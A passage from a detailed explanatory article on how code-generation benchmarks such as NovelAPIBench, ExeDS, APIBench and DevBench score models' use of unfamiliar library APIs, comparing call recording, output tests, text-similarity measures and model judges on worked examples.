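GPT-5-mini uses this material to write the tasks. Each task has a description, a program with a gap, and a reference solution that fills the gap. The tasks have three levels of difficulty, depending on how much surrounding code the call has to fit into.

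Each task must then pass three filters. The reference solution must pass the task's own test, the tested model must fail all three attempts without any of the collected information, and a stronger model must solve the task when given all of it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the study's main model, this leaves 1,670 tasks on 856 APIs from 20 libraries.

A few libraries may supply many of these tasks. In an earlier version of the benchmark, 563 of 1,921 tasks came from diffusers, a library for generating images, and only one came from Flask, a library for building websites.

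### Scores that start near zero

The second filter removes every task that the model solved in three attempts, so the model's score without help is close to zero. That score therefore doesn't measure how often the model fails on new APIs in general. The share of all generated tasks that the model failed would be a better measure.

The model can still solve some of the remaining tasks. If it has a 30% chance of solving a task, it will fail all three attempts about 34% of the time (0.7³), and the task will stay in the set. The three attempts also use a temperature of 0.8, while the final score comes from one answer generated without randomness.

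The third filter affects the scores with help because it drops tasks that even a strong model can't solve from the documentation. Together, the two filters make documentation look more useful than it would on an unfiltered set. They are much less of a problem when comparing different kinds of documentation on the same tasks.

Each model gets its own set because an API that is new to one model may be familiar to another. The filter checks what each model can do, since release dates are a poor guide to which APIs it knows. Liu and colleagues' earlier version gives September 2024 as the end of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's training data, nine months after the older releases in the current version, so the model may have seen some of the "new" APIs.

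NovelAPIBench is also easier to keep up to date than TorchDataEval, which lost its value as models learned TorchData. Anyone can rerun the NovelAPIBench filter on a new model, or repeat the whole process with newer releases.

However, scores on different sets are not comparable, because a model with more prior knowledge gets a harder set. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the six models they tested on the 1,405 tasks that appear in all six sets. This is fairer, but it removes every task that even one of the models could solve unaided, so the comparison leaves out most of the better-informed models' prior knowledge.

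All six are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, well below the leading models of 2026. The third filter almost guarantees that a model as strong as the one it uses would score close to 100% with full documentation, so the current set would be a poor test of how well such a model uses documentation.

### How the recorder works

One task uses DeepChem, a library for machine learning in chemistry and biology. The program has to take the authentication fields out of a request and raise a `ValueError` if any are missing. The required API is `get_and_pop_keys`, which removes the given keys from a dictionary and returns them with their values. Here are simplified versions of two answers:

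```python
# with hand-written code
auth, missing = {}, []
for field in fields:
    if field in request:
        auth[field] = request.pop(field)
    else:
        missing.append(field)
if missing:
    raise ValueError(f"Missing fields: {missing}")

# with the required API
try:
    auth = get_and_pop_keys(request, fields)
except KeyError as e:
    raise ValueError(f"Missing fields: {e}") from e
```

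Both answers come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with full documentation in the prompt, the first before further training and the second after. NovelAPIBench rejects the first answer, although an output test on a complete request would accept both because they then produce the same dictionary.

To find out whether an answer calls the API, the scorer replaces the API with a wrapper before it runs the program. The wrapper passes each call on to the real API, so the program works as usual, and it keeps a record. A minimal version for this task might look like this, where `misc` is the DeepChem module that contains the function:

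```python
calls = []
real = misc.get_and_pop_keys

def recorder(*args, **kwargs):
    value = real(*args, **kwargs)
    calls.append(value)
    return value

misc.get_and_pop_keys = recorder
```

Libraries often offer the same function under several import paths, so a full recorder also has to replace the function at every path, as the recorder in the earlier version does. If the API is a class, that recorder substitutes a subclass so that checks of an object's type still work.

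After the run, the scorer requires at least one recorded call, then compares the record with the one from the reference solution. When Liu and colleagues screened the tasks, the scorer compared the API's return values in 44.8% of them and the arguments in 42.1%. In the other 13.1%, it only checked that the answer had called the API or defined a subclass of it, so a call with the wrong arguments can pass as long as the program doesn't crash.

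For most tasks, this checks the call more strictly than earlier benchmarks do. For example, the call with swapped group and user names passes in CloudAPIBench but would fail a comparison of arguments.

Recording calls is also more reliable than DS-1000's method of searching the program text. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered 348 tasks with full documentation, and 31 answers made no recorded call. In 18 of them, the model had written its own implementation without naming the API. Another six defined a new function or class with the API's name, six mentioned the API but never called it, and one contained no usable code. A simple search would have found the API's name in 12 of the 31 answers, even though none made a recorded call to it.

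### Wrong programs that pass and right ones that fail

The scorer does not compare the program's final output with the expected output, a limit that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the authentication task, an answer could call `get_and_pop_keys` correctly and then overwrite the result with `auth = {}`. The recorded calls would still match those of the reference solution, so the answer would pass if it ran without an error.

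The recorder is better at detecting mistakes made before the call to the required API. In the NdonnxEval task of scaling a table's rows, for example, a program might base the scaling factor on the sum instead of the mean. Comparing arguments could probably detect this if the program passed the factor to the required API, but would miss it if the program calculated the factor after that call.

The earlier version did test some final outputs. One task was to keep a list of products ranked by score, using a list class from the database library SQLAlchemy that updates each item's position. The test required a call to the class and also checked that the product with the highest score came first. But when three of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks, they flagged about 10% of the tests as too strict or too lenient.

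Comparing calls can also reject a correct program. Suppose the reference solution passes all the fields to `get_and_pop_keys` at once, while an answer calls it once per field and combines the results. The final dictionary is the same, but the answer makes more calls, and each returns something different from the reference call, so it would presumably fail.

Whether the hand-written loop should fail depends partly on the user's goal. A company that wants its programmers to use a shared, maintained function has good reason to reject the loop, but someone who just needs the fields extracted would accept it.

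This also affects how to read the scores without documentation. In that condition, 78.2% of the answers on the same 348 tasks were bypasses, Liu and colleagues' term for answers that reimplement the API or define a replacement under its name, whether or not the result is right. Some of these programs may have worked correctly. A near-zero score therefore shows that the model didn't use the new API, but is weak evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

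Another limit is that each task requires only one API. An answer may call others, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can combine several unfamiliar ones. NumbaEval tasks need nearly seven APIs on average, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved only about a quarter of them in Zhang and colleagues' oracle experiment. The same model scored 71.4% on NovelAPIBench with full documentation. The number of APIs explains only part of this gap, because NumbaEval involves GPU programming, which is difficult in itself, and the two benchmarks filtered their tasks differently. Still, a high score on NovelAPIBench doesn't imply that a model can write a long program with a library it has never seen.

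### Examples, signatures and source code

The main experiment puts different parts of the collected information into the prompt. These are the pass@1 scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on its 1,670 tasks:

| Information about the required API | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Description | 3.2% |
| Signature | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Examples | 67.2% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% |
| All four | 71.4% |

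Examples alone worked nearly as well as everything together. The results were similar for the other five models. On the shared tasks, examples beat signatures by 17.9 to 25.3 points, and adding the description and source code to signatures and examples changed the score by less than two points.

The result for descriptions looks surprisingly poor, probably because a description may not include the API's name, and a model can hardly call an API without its name. The sample in the earlier version explains at length what a class does without naming it.

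Source code helped more than the signature, perhaps because it shows both the parameters and what the function does with them. Adding source code to the documentation lowered the same model's score on NumbaEval, but there the model was given the source of seven functions, which is much harder to use than the source of one.

GPT-5-mini wrote the tasks from material that included the examples, so examples may have an unfair advantage, as they did in Chen and colleagues' main experiment. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with new examples that had not been used to write or filter the tasks. The scores were lower, but the main findings held.

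Adding the signature to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for APIs whose signature had changed, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new APIs. An example shows one call that works, but it doesn't show that a parameter the model learned earlier no longer exists.

### A different ranking in the earlier version

The earlier version reached a different conclusion with the same Qwen model:

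| Information about the required API | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 21.7% | 43.0% |
| Examples | 18.2% | 67.2% |
| Signature and examples | 19.0% | 69.5% |
| All four | 20.5% | 71.4% |

The signature with the description was the best combination at that time, at 23.5%. Liu and colleagues recommended it and advised library developers that a paragraph of explanation was an easier way to prevent wrong API choices than working examples.

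Import errors probably explain much of the difference. In the earlier version, they made up about half of the model's failures in one experiment with documentation. The model often chose the right API but tried to import it from the wrong module. In the current version's 348-task experiment, only 13 of 100 failures were import errors. The earlier ranking may therefore have depended heavily on which kinds of information led the model to import from the wrong module.

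The tasks, filters and tests also changed between the two versions, so the causes are hard to separate. The current finding about examples has better support, since it holds for six models and in the test with fresh examples. But the reversal shows that even a comparison on a thousand tasks can depend on how the benchmark is built.

### When the model has to find the documentation

All the scores above come from an oracle setting. Liu and colleagues also had a program search the information collected on all candidate APIs in the same field, including some without tasks, and add the five best-matching passages to the prompt. With all four kinds of information available, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 51.0% this way, compared with 71.4% in the oracle setting.

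Search errors explain only part of this. On 960 tasks, the five passages included the required API for every kind of information compared, but the model did worse than when it received the right documentation directly. The other passages may have distracted it or made the wrong API look suitable. A similar problem occurred on CloudAPIBench when the search returned the wrong API, but in these 960 tasks the prompt also contained the right one.

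The rate at which a search finds the required API therefore overstates how useful the search is, because the model also has to identify the relevant passage.

### Six kinds of failure

Each failed answer gets one of six labels. The table defines each label and gives the number of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's answers that received it on the 348 tasks with full documentation.

| Label | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
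| WrongAPISelection | The answer uses a wrong or invented API, or bypasses the right one | 33 |
| WrongImport | It names the right API but imports it wrongly or not at all | 13 |
| WrongSyntax | It is not valid Python | 4 |
| WrongParam | It calls the right API with incorrect arguments | 12 |
| WrongShapeDtype | The data have a shape or type that the API doesn't accept | 1 |
| WrongLogic | The arguments are acceptable, but the surrounding code is wrong | 37 |

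A program assigns the label in simple cases, such as a syntax error. GPT-5-mini assigns the rest based on the task, the code, its calls and the error message.

The labels show how each piece of information helps. Without any information about the API, 83.1% of answers on the main set used the wrong API or bypassed the right one. Providing only the API's name reduced this to 41.9%. Adding the parameters cut argument errors from 19.4% of answers to 6.6%. With full documentation, errors in the surrounding code became the largest group, and more detail about the API is unlikely to fix them all. The scorer also misses some of these errors because it doesn't check the final output.

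For the earlier version, two of the researchers checked GPT-5-mini's labels by classifying failed answers without seeing those labels. They agreed with each other on 90.2% of the 61 answers they both labelled, and GPT-5-mini agreed with each of them on about 84%. It was most reliable on wrong API selection, where one researcher confirmed 18 of its 19 labels, compared with 9 of 13 for import errors and 11 of 17 for shape or type errors.

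Large shifts between the labels are therefore believable, but small ones may come from labelling errors. Liu and colleagues advised against relying on differences of up to about 5 points in the less reliable categories.

### What training changed

The 348 tasks come from an experiment on whether further training helps a model use new APIs. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks for one set of APIs and tested it on APIs outside that set. They used ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and RAFT, a variant whose training prompts also contain irrelevant documentation.

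With full documentation, the untrained model solved 248 of the tasks (71.3%). Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 288 (82.8%) and RAFT to 297 (85.3%). Without documentation, training on other APIs helped very little. The training apparently made the models better at using documentation but, as one would expect, did not teach them the new APIs.

Bypasses fell from 24 answers (6.9%) to one (0.3%) with either method. That drop alone can't explain the improvement. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 57 of the 100 tasks it had failed before, and only 23 of those failures were API selection errors. Another 16 were errors in the surrounding code. The model also failed 17 tasks it had previously solved.

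Scores for larger Qwen2.5-Coder models needed less correction. With full documentation, the bypass rate was 7.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 1.4% for 14 billion and 1.0% for 32 billion, though each model had its own set of tasks. The highest rate among the six models tested was 12.1%, for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the model on two tasks for each API and tested it on a third task for the same API, without documentation. Under the usual training schedule, it solved 1.9% of the test tasks. Longer training raised this to 19.5%, compared with 1.9% for a model trained for just as long on other APIs. The model solved 97.4% of its training tasks, so it had largely memorised the answers rather than learned to use the APIs in new programs.

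PriCoder's training achieved more on NdonnxEval, but it used more than a hundred examples per API. NovelAPIBench also starts from tasks that the model has failed three times, while NdonnxEval includes tasks that the model could solve at the start.

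## How text comparison, call checks and output tests judge the same answers

NovelAPIBench rejects hand-written code that NdonnxEval would accept, and CloudAPIBench accepts some calls that an output test would reject. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore differ partly because the benchmarks judge answers differently. Applying several scoring methods to the same answers shows how large this effect can be.

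### Six answers to one task

Take the TorchDataEval task from Zan and colleagues in which a pipeline goes through the numbers 1, 2 and 3 six times, with `datapipe.cycle(6)` as the reference solution. Here it is with five other possible answers:

```python
from torchdata.datapipes.iter import IterableWrapper
datapipe = IterableWrapper([1, 2, 3])

datapipe.cycle(6)                # the reference solution
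datapipe.cycle(count=6)          # the same call with a named argument
datapipe.loop(6)                 # an invented method
datapipe.cycle()                 # no limit
IterableWrapper([1, 2, 3] * 6)   # a Python list repeated by hand
datapipe.repeat(6)               # each item repeated in place
```

According to the *Cycler* page in PyTorch's documentation, `cycle` takes an optional `count` and repeats forever without one. The first two answers therefore do the same thing, while `cycle()` is a valid call that never finishes. According to the *Repeater* page, `repeat` yields each element several times before moving to the next, so the last answer gives six 1s, then six 2s, then six 3s.

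This is true only for some versions of TorchData. PyTorch documents `repeat` for version 0.5, but its page on `cycle` for version 0.4 doesn't mention `repeat`, which may not have existed then. The release notes in Safety's *Torchdata* give 0.9 as the last version with these pipelines, so even the reference solution fails in later versions.

The table compares exact match with five other scorers:

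- API-name match looks for a call to `cycle`.
- Signature binding accepts valid calls to any real API.
- The item count is a weak test, which checks only that the pipeline produces 18 items.
- The full output test checks every item and the order.
- The last scorer also requires a recorded call to `cycle`.

All three tests have a time limit.

| Answer | Exact match | API name | Signature binding | Item count | Full output | Full output and recorded call |
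|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cycle(6)` | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `cycle(count=6)` | fail (wrong) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `loop(6)` | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| `cycle()` | fail | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | fail | fail | fail |
| `[1, 2, 3] * 6` | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `repeat(6)` | fail | fail | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | fail | fail |
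| Score | 17% | 50% | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

A model that gave these six answers would score anywhere from 17% to 83%, depending on the scorer.

Exact match wrongly rejects `cycle(count=6)` when the reference answer is `cycle(6)`, because the text differs. A scorer could avoid this by rewriting every call in one standard form, but it would still reject a correct program that first stored the 6 in a variable.

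API-name match accepts `cycle()` because it ignores the arguments. Signature binding checks the arguments but still accepts the call, because `count` is optional. It also accepts `repeat(6)`, a valid call to a real API that does something else. CloudAPIBench's version of binding requires the expected API, so it would reject `repeat(6)` and the repeated list but would still accept `cycle()`.

`repeat(6)` passes the item count because it produces 18 items, although in the wrong order. `cycle()` fails only because the program runs out of time. Reading just the first 18 items would avoid that wait, but `cycle()` would then pass even the full comparison, since its first 18 items are right. To reject it, the test would have to try to read a 19th item.

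API-name match and the full output test both give a score of 50%, but they differ on two answers. API-name match accepts the endless pipeline, and the full output test accepts the repeated list. The right verdict on the repeated list depends on the purpose of the test, so no verdict on it is marked as wrong.

### How text measures give partial credit

Other string-based measures score an answer between 0 and 1. Edit similarity uses the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. It divides this number by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. The answer `datapipe.cycle()` needs one insertion to become the 17-character reference solution, so its similarity is 1 − 1/17, or 0.94.

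BLEU compares short sequences of tokens, which here are names, numbers and punctuation marks:

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the reference solution, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and so on up to sequences of four. The factor b lowers the score of an answer that is too short. It equals e^(1 − r/c) if the answer's length c is below the reference length r, and 1 otherwise.

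The reference solution has six tokens and `datapipe.cycle()` has five. The four shares are 5/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and b is 0.82, which gives a BLEU score of 0.58. These are the scores for all six answers:

| Answer | Edit similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `cycle(6)` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| `cycle()` | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| `cycle(count=6)` | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| `loop(6)` | 0.71 | 0 |
| `repeat(6)` | 0.67 | 0 |
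| `[1, 2, 3] * 6` | 0.20 | 0 |

Both measures score the endless pipeline, `cycle()`, above a correct answer, `cycle(count=6)`. BLEU also gives three answers zero because they share no sequence of four tokens with the reference solution. Such zeros matter less in practice because researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole set of answers. The zeros did not cause the ranking error between `cycle()` and `cycle(count=6)`.

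Measures designed for code also compare structure. The part of CodeBLEU that compares syntax trees ignores names, so the invented `datapipe.loop(6)` gets a full score on that part. RUBY compares graphs of how the parts of each program depend on one another. If it can't build the graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if that also fails, it counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other.

### Comparisons with programmers' grades

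Early research on code generation commonly used these measures, although few people had checked whether they agreed with human judgement. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) asked programmers to grade answers from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). One of their two datasets had 472 tasks from Stack Overflow, most of which needed a single line of Python.

Codex and the best version of an older model, TranX, had nearly the same BLEU score on these tasks, 33.0 and 33.1, but the programmers gave Codex 59.9 out of 100 and TranX 40.1. Codex also scored clearly higher on CodeBLEU and ChrF, which counts shared sequences of one to six characters. Three versions of TranX did not differ significantly in CodeBLEU, though the programmers' grades for them ranged from 26.7 to 40.1.

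To get more comparisons, the researchers created extra "models" by replacing some of the real models' answers with better or worse ones. They checked how often each measure disagreed with the programmers about which of two models was better, or whether the models differed at all. The disagreement rate was 8.5% for ChrF, 16.5% for CodeBLEU, 18.0% for BLEU and 19.2% for RUBY. CodeBLEU and RUBY, the two measures designed for code, were therefore no more reliable than ChrF, which simply compares characters, at least on very short programs. A lead of less than five points was not reliable on any of the six measures in the study.

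BLEU can also score useless code too highly. One task was to join the strings in `['a', 'b', 'c']`. A model generated `set(['a','b','b'])`, which joins nothing and gets one of the strings wrong, but it scored 48 out of 100.

The best argument for text measures is that tests usually give no credit for a near miss. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the example of removing the `None` values from a dictionary. One answer rebuilds the dictionary with a filter, but it has an extra bracket and the filter would also remove zeros. Another lists all the values. Both fail, but a programmer could repair the first in seconds. This is a good reason to report closeness alongside test results, but BLEU and edit similarity measure it poorly. BLEU gives `cycle()` 0.58 and `repeat(6)` 0, although each needs only one small repair.

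### ExeDS: the same models by text and by output

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, introduced ExeDS, a set of 534 tasks from Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, code and results. All the tasks come from notebooks that use pandas. The researchers ran each answer, compared what it printed with the expected output, and calculated three text measures for the same answers. These are the results for five of the eight models, on a scale of 0 to 100:

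| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Exact match | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 26.4 | 28.6 | 1.5 | 12.7 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 9.1 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 13.3 |
| PyMT5 | 25.7 | 35.8 | 2.8 | 19.7 |
| Codex | 3.9 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 27.7 |
| JuPyT5 | 35.3 | 41.1 | 6.2 | 31.6 |

Codex scored lowest of the five models on every text measure but came second on the output tests. The other four, unlike Codex, had further training on about 120,000 notebook examples. That training probably taught them to write in the style of the reference solutions, which raises text scores whether or not the code works.

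Exact match was far too strict. JuPyT5 produced the right output for 31.6% of the tasks but matched the reference text for only 6.2%, so exact match rejected at least 80% of the model's correct answers.

The output check had faults too. Huang and colleagues classified 50 JuPyT5 answers that ran but gave the wrong output. In 8% of them, the code did the job but never called `print()`, so the scorer had nothing to compare. Another 24% printed too much, which may have included the right result. The scorer could also accept wrong answers, because it rounded numbers to two decimal places. Statistics are the most common subject in ExeDS, and rounding would make p-values of 0.001 and 0.004 look identical.

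### Newer evidence on CodeBLEU

Benchmarks have since largely switched to running the code. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the de facto standard. Some newer studies still calculate CodeBLEU and show where it can and can't be useful.

*CONCUR* (2026) tests whether models can write concurrent programs, which do several things at the same time. Correct programs had a slightly higher median CodeBLEU score (0.536) than incorrect ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Most models, including GPT-5, scored between 0.45 and 0.58, and Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.47 to 0.50 despite very low pass rates. Concurrent programs are hard to judge by text comparison because a small mistake in the order of two steps can break a program while barely changing its text.

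*PROBE* (2026) is more favourable to CodeBLEU, finding that models with higher scores also tended to pass more tests. It compares each answer with several reference solutions and keeps the highest score, which reduces the penalty for solving a task in a different way. The two findings are compatible, because averaging over many tasks can put models in roughly the right order even if the measure often misjudges single answers.

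A text measure is especially unreliable when right answers are rare. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tested how well several measures could find Python functions that behave alike when run. Only about 2% of the comparisons counted as matches. Every measure ranked a randomly chosen match above a randomly chosen non-match more than 80% of the time. But if a cut-off caught all 20 matches among 1,000 comparisons and wrongly accepted 10% of the others, it would accept 98 non-matches, and five out of six accepted cases would be wrong. The same problem is likely on unfamiliar libraries, where scores are often near zero and right answers are therefore rare.

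In that study, language models used as judges did much better than CodeBLEU, but their results depended on the prompt and on which model was the judge.

### Gorilla's APIBench: matching the call

A scorer can also use a syntax tree to find the API call and ignore the rest of the program. *Gorilla* (Patil et al., 2023) used this method and introduced APIBench, a benchmark of more than 1,600 APIs for loading machine learning models from three public collections. A typical answer calls `torch.hub.load` with a collection name and a model name.

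The scorer turns the answer into a syntax tree and looks for a part that matches a call in its database. The function name and the important arguments must match, but optional ones such as `pretrained=True` may differ. The scorer counts a call as invented if it matches nothing in the database, and as a wrong choice if it matches an API that doesn't suit the task.

A matcher that treated 6 as an important argument would correct one of the errors in the six-answer table by rejecting `cycle()`, which name matching and binding both accept. The benchmark author would still have to decide which arguments matter, and the matcher would reject the repeated list.

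Patil and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the scorer that 78 of them called the right API. When they ran the code, only 72 worked, because of problems in the surrounding code. The two counts are close, but these answers load a model, which usually takes a single call. In the longer programs of NdonnxEval and NumbaEval, much more can go wrong around the calls.

### How often tests give the wrong verdict

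An output test catches only the errors that its inputs trigger and its comparisons detect. The best-known measurement of this limit comes from HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues report that GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% (145 of 164 tasks) to 76.2% (125 tasks) with the extra tests. The original tests had therefore accepted 20 of GPT-4's 39 wrong answers, and 14% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

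In the DS-1000 audit, by contrast, only 1.8% of accepted answers were wrong, although DS-1000 has far fewer tests per task. The two figures come from different models and methods.

Weak tests can also distort a ranking because they miss errors that appear only in unusual cases. This inflates the score of a model that writes plausible code with such errors more than the score of a model that either solves a task or fails obviously.

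Researchers have measured wrongly rejected answers less often, perhaps because finding them requires reading failed code. The DS-1000 audit found that 0.5% of rejected answers were wrongly rejected, while the ExeDS analysis found at least 8% among answers that ran but printed text that didn't match the expected output. DS-1000 checks the value of a variable, whereas ExeDS compares printed text, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the calculation. Checking values is usually better for API tasks, because a test that compared printed text could reject even `cycle(6)` if the answer printed the pipeline object instead of its contents.

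### DevBench: tests, text and a model as judge

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) combines all three kinds of evidence on one set of answers. Microsoft researchers analysed records of more than a billion code completions to find out what programmers struggle with. Three older language models then wrote tasks based on those difficulties, and people reviewed them. The benchmark has 1,800 tasks in six programming languages, and 300 of the tasks are about using APIs.

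The tests are hidden from the model being scored. One text measure checks whether the first line matches the reference solution exactly. The other, cosine similarity, compares how often each token occurs, regardless of order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gives each answer up to 10 points for relevance and helpfulness. It is not given the test results or the name of the model being scored.

| Model | API tasks: tests passed | API tasks: first line matches | API tasks: cosine similarity | All tasks: tests passed | All tasks: judge's score |
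|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 46.7% | 0.67 | 43.5% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.5% | 46.3% | 0.67 | 43.3% | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 39.7% | 0.60 | 40.5% | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.6% | 40.0% | 0.63 | 35.8% | 9.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 26.6% | 29.7% | 0.54 | 32.1% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.1% | 41.0% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 5.6 |

On the API tasks, Qwen3.6-27B matched the first line slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed only about half as many tests. An answer can begin with the right call and go wrong later. Cosine similarity follows the test results more closely here but, like BLEU, can score a wrong answer above a correct one. When punctuation marks count as tokens, the endless `cycle()` scores 0.91 and the correct `cycle(count=6)` scores 0.87.

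The judge ranks the models very differently. It gave Mistral Medium 3.5 the highest score, although four of the other five models in the table passed more tests. Kumarappan and colleagues explain that the judge rates whether code looks useful in its context, not whether it runs. That explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In C#, the same model passed no tests, and its answers had a cosine similarity of 0.00 to the reference solutions, meaning almost no overlap. The judge still gave them 9.26 out of 10. Relevant, helpful code should share at least some names with the reference, so the answers or the scoring may have had a technical fault.

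The researchers compared the judge's scores with human grades on 450 answers. The rank correlation was 0.81, but the two differed by more than two points in 50 cases. The judge's score was too high in 31 of these, most often because it missed a small logical error such as a wrong boundary or variable. Its score was too low in the other 19, including six with unusual but correct code. Such a judge would probably accept `cycle(count=6)` as correct, which exact match can't do. But using `repeat` instead of `cycle` is the kind of subtle error it tends to miss.

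DevBench also supports testing API use separately. Across 54 combinations of model and language, the rank correlation between API scores and scores for understanding the purpose of code was only 0.16. The low pass rates are harder to interpret because DevBench limited answers to 800 tokens. If that limit included a model's reasoning, some answers may have been cut off.

### Whether a bypass is a correct answer

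In one of DevBench's API tasks, the model is told to get parts of a C# array using two special operators. The reference solution gets the last of eight numbers with `data[^1]`. The published checks test only the resulting values, so `data[7]` would presumably pass too, even though it doesn't use the required operator. The repeated list in the TorchData example is a similar case, except that there is no explicit instruction to use `cycle`.

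If the user only wants the numbers in the right order, the repeated list is correct. Bypassing the library can even be better, since plain Python won't break when TorchData removes an API and is easier to read for someone who doesn't know the library. Rejecting such an answer would understate the model's ability.

If a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can select an API, the same answer is a miss, because it gives no evidence that the model knows `cycle` exists. A company may also require its own function, for example because that function records who accessed the data.

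Some objections to bypasses are about behaviour, and better tests can settle those. The repeated list never uses `datapipe`, so it would fail if the test supplied a pipeline with other numbers. `IterableWrapper(list(datapipe) * 6)` would pass that test, but it loads everything into memory, whereas `cycle` reads through the source again each time. A test with a very large pipeline and a memory limit could detect the difference. An answer that passed all of these tests would be a good solution in practice, and the only remaining reason to reject it would be that the benchmark or the user requires `cycle`.

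Requiring one API can also reject answers that use the library correctly. TorchData has a `concat` method that joins pipelines, so `datapipe.concat(*[datapipe] * 5)` should also go through the numbers six times. It's clumsy, but it shows knowledge of TorchData. A recorder that logs only `cycle` calls would reject it along with the plain Python list. A list of acceptable alternatives, like CloudAPIBench's, would reduce these false rejections.

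In NovelAPIBench, bypasses were far more common when models had no documentation. Counting working bypasses as correct could therefore raise the score without documentation much more than the score with it, and make documentation look less useful.

A benchmark can report two scores instead of choosing one, as RustEvo² does, but one of them should count only answers that both work and use the API. Of the six TorchData answers, 50% pass the full output test, and 33% pass it with a recorded call to the required API. The difference is the share of answers that worked without that API, and readers can decide whether to count them.
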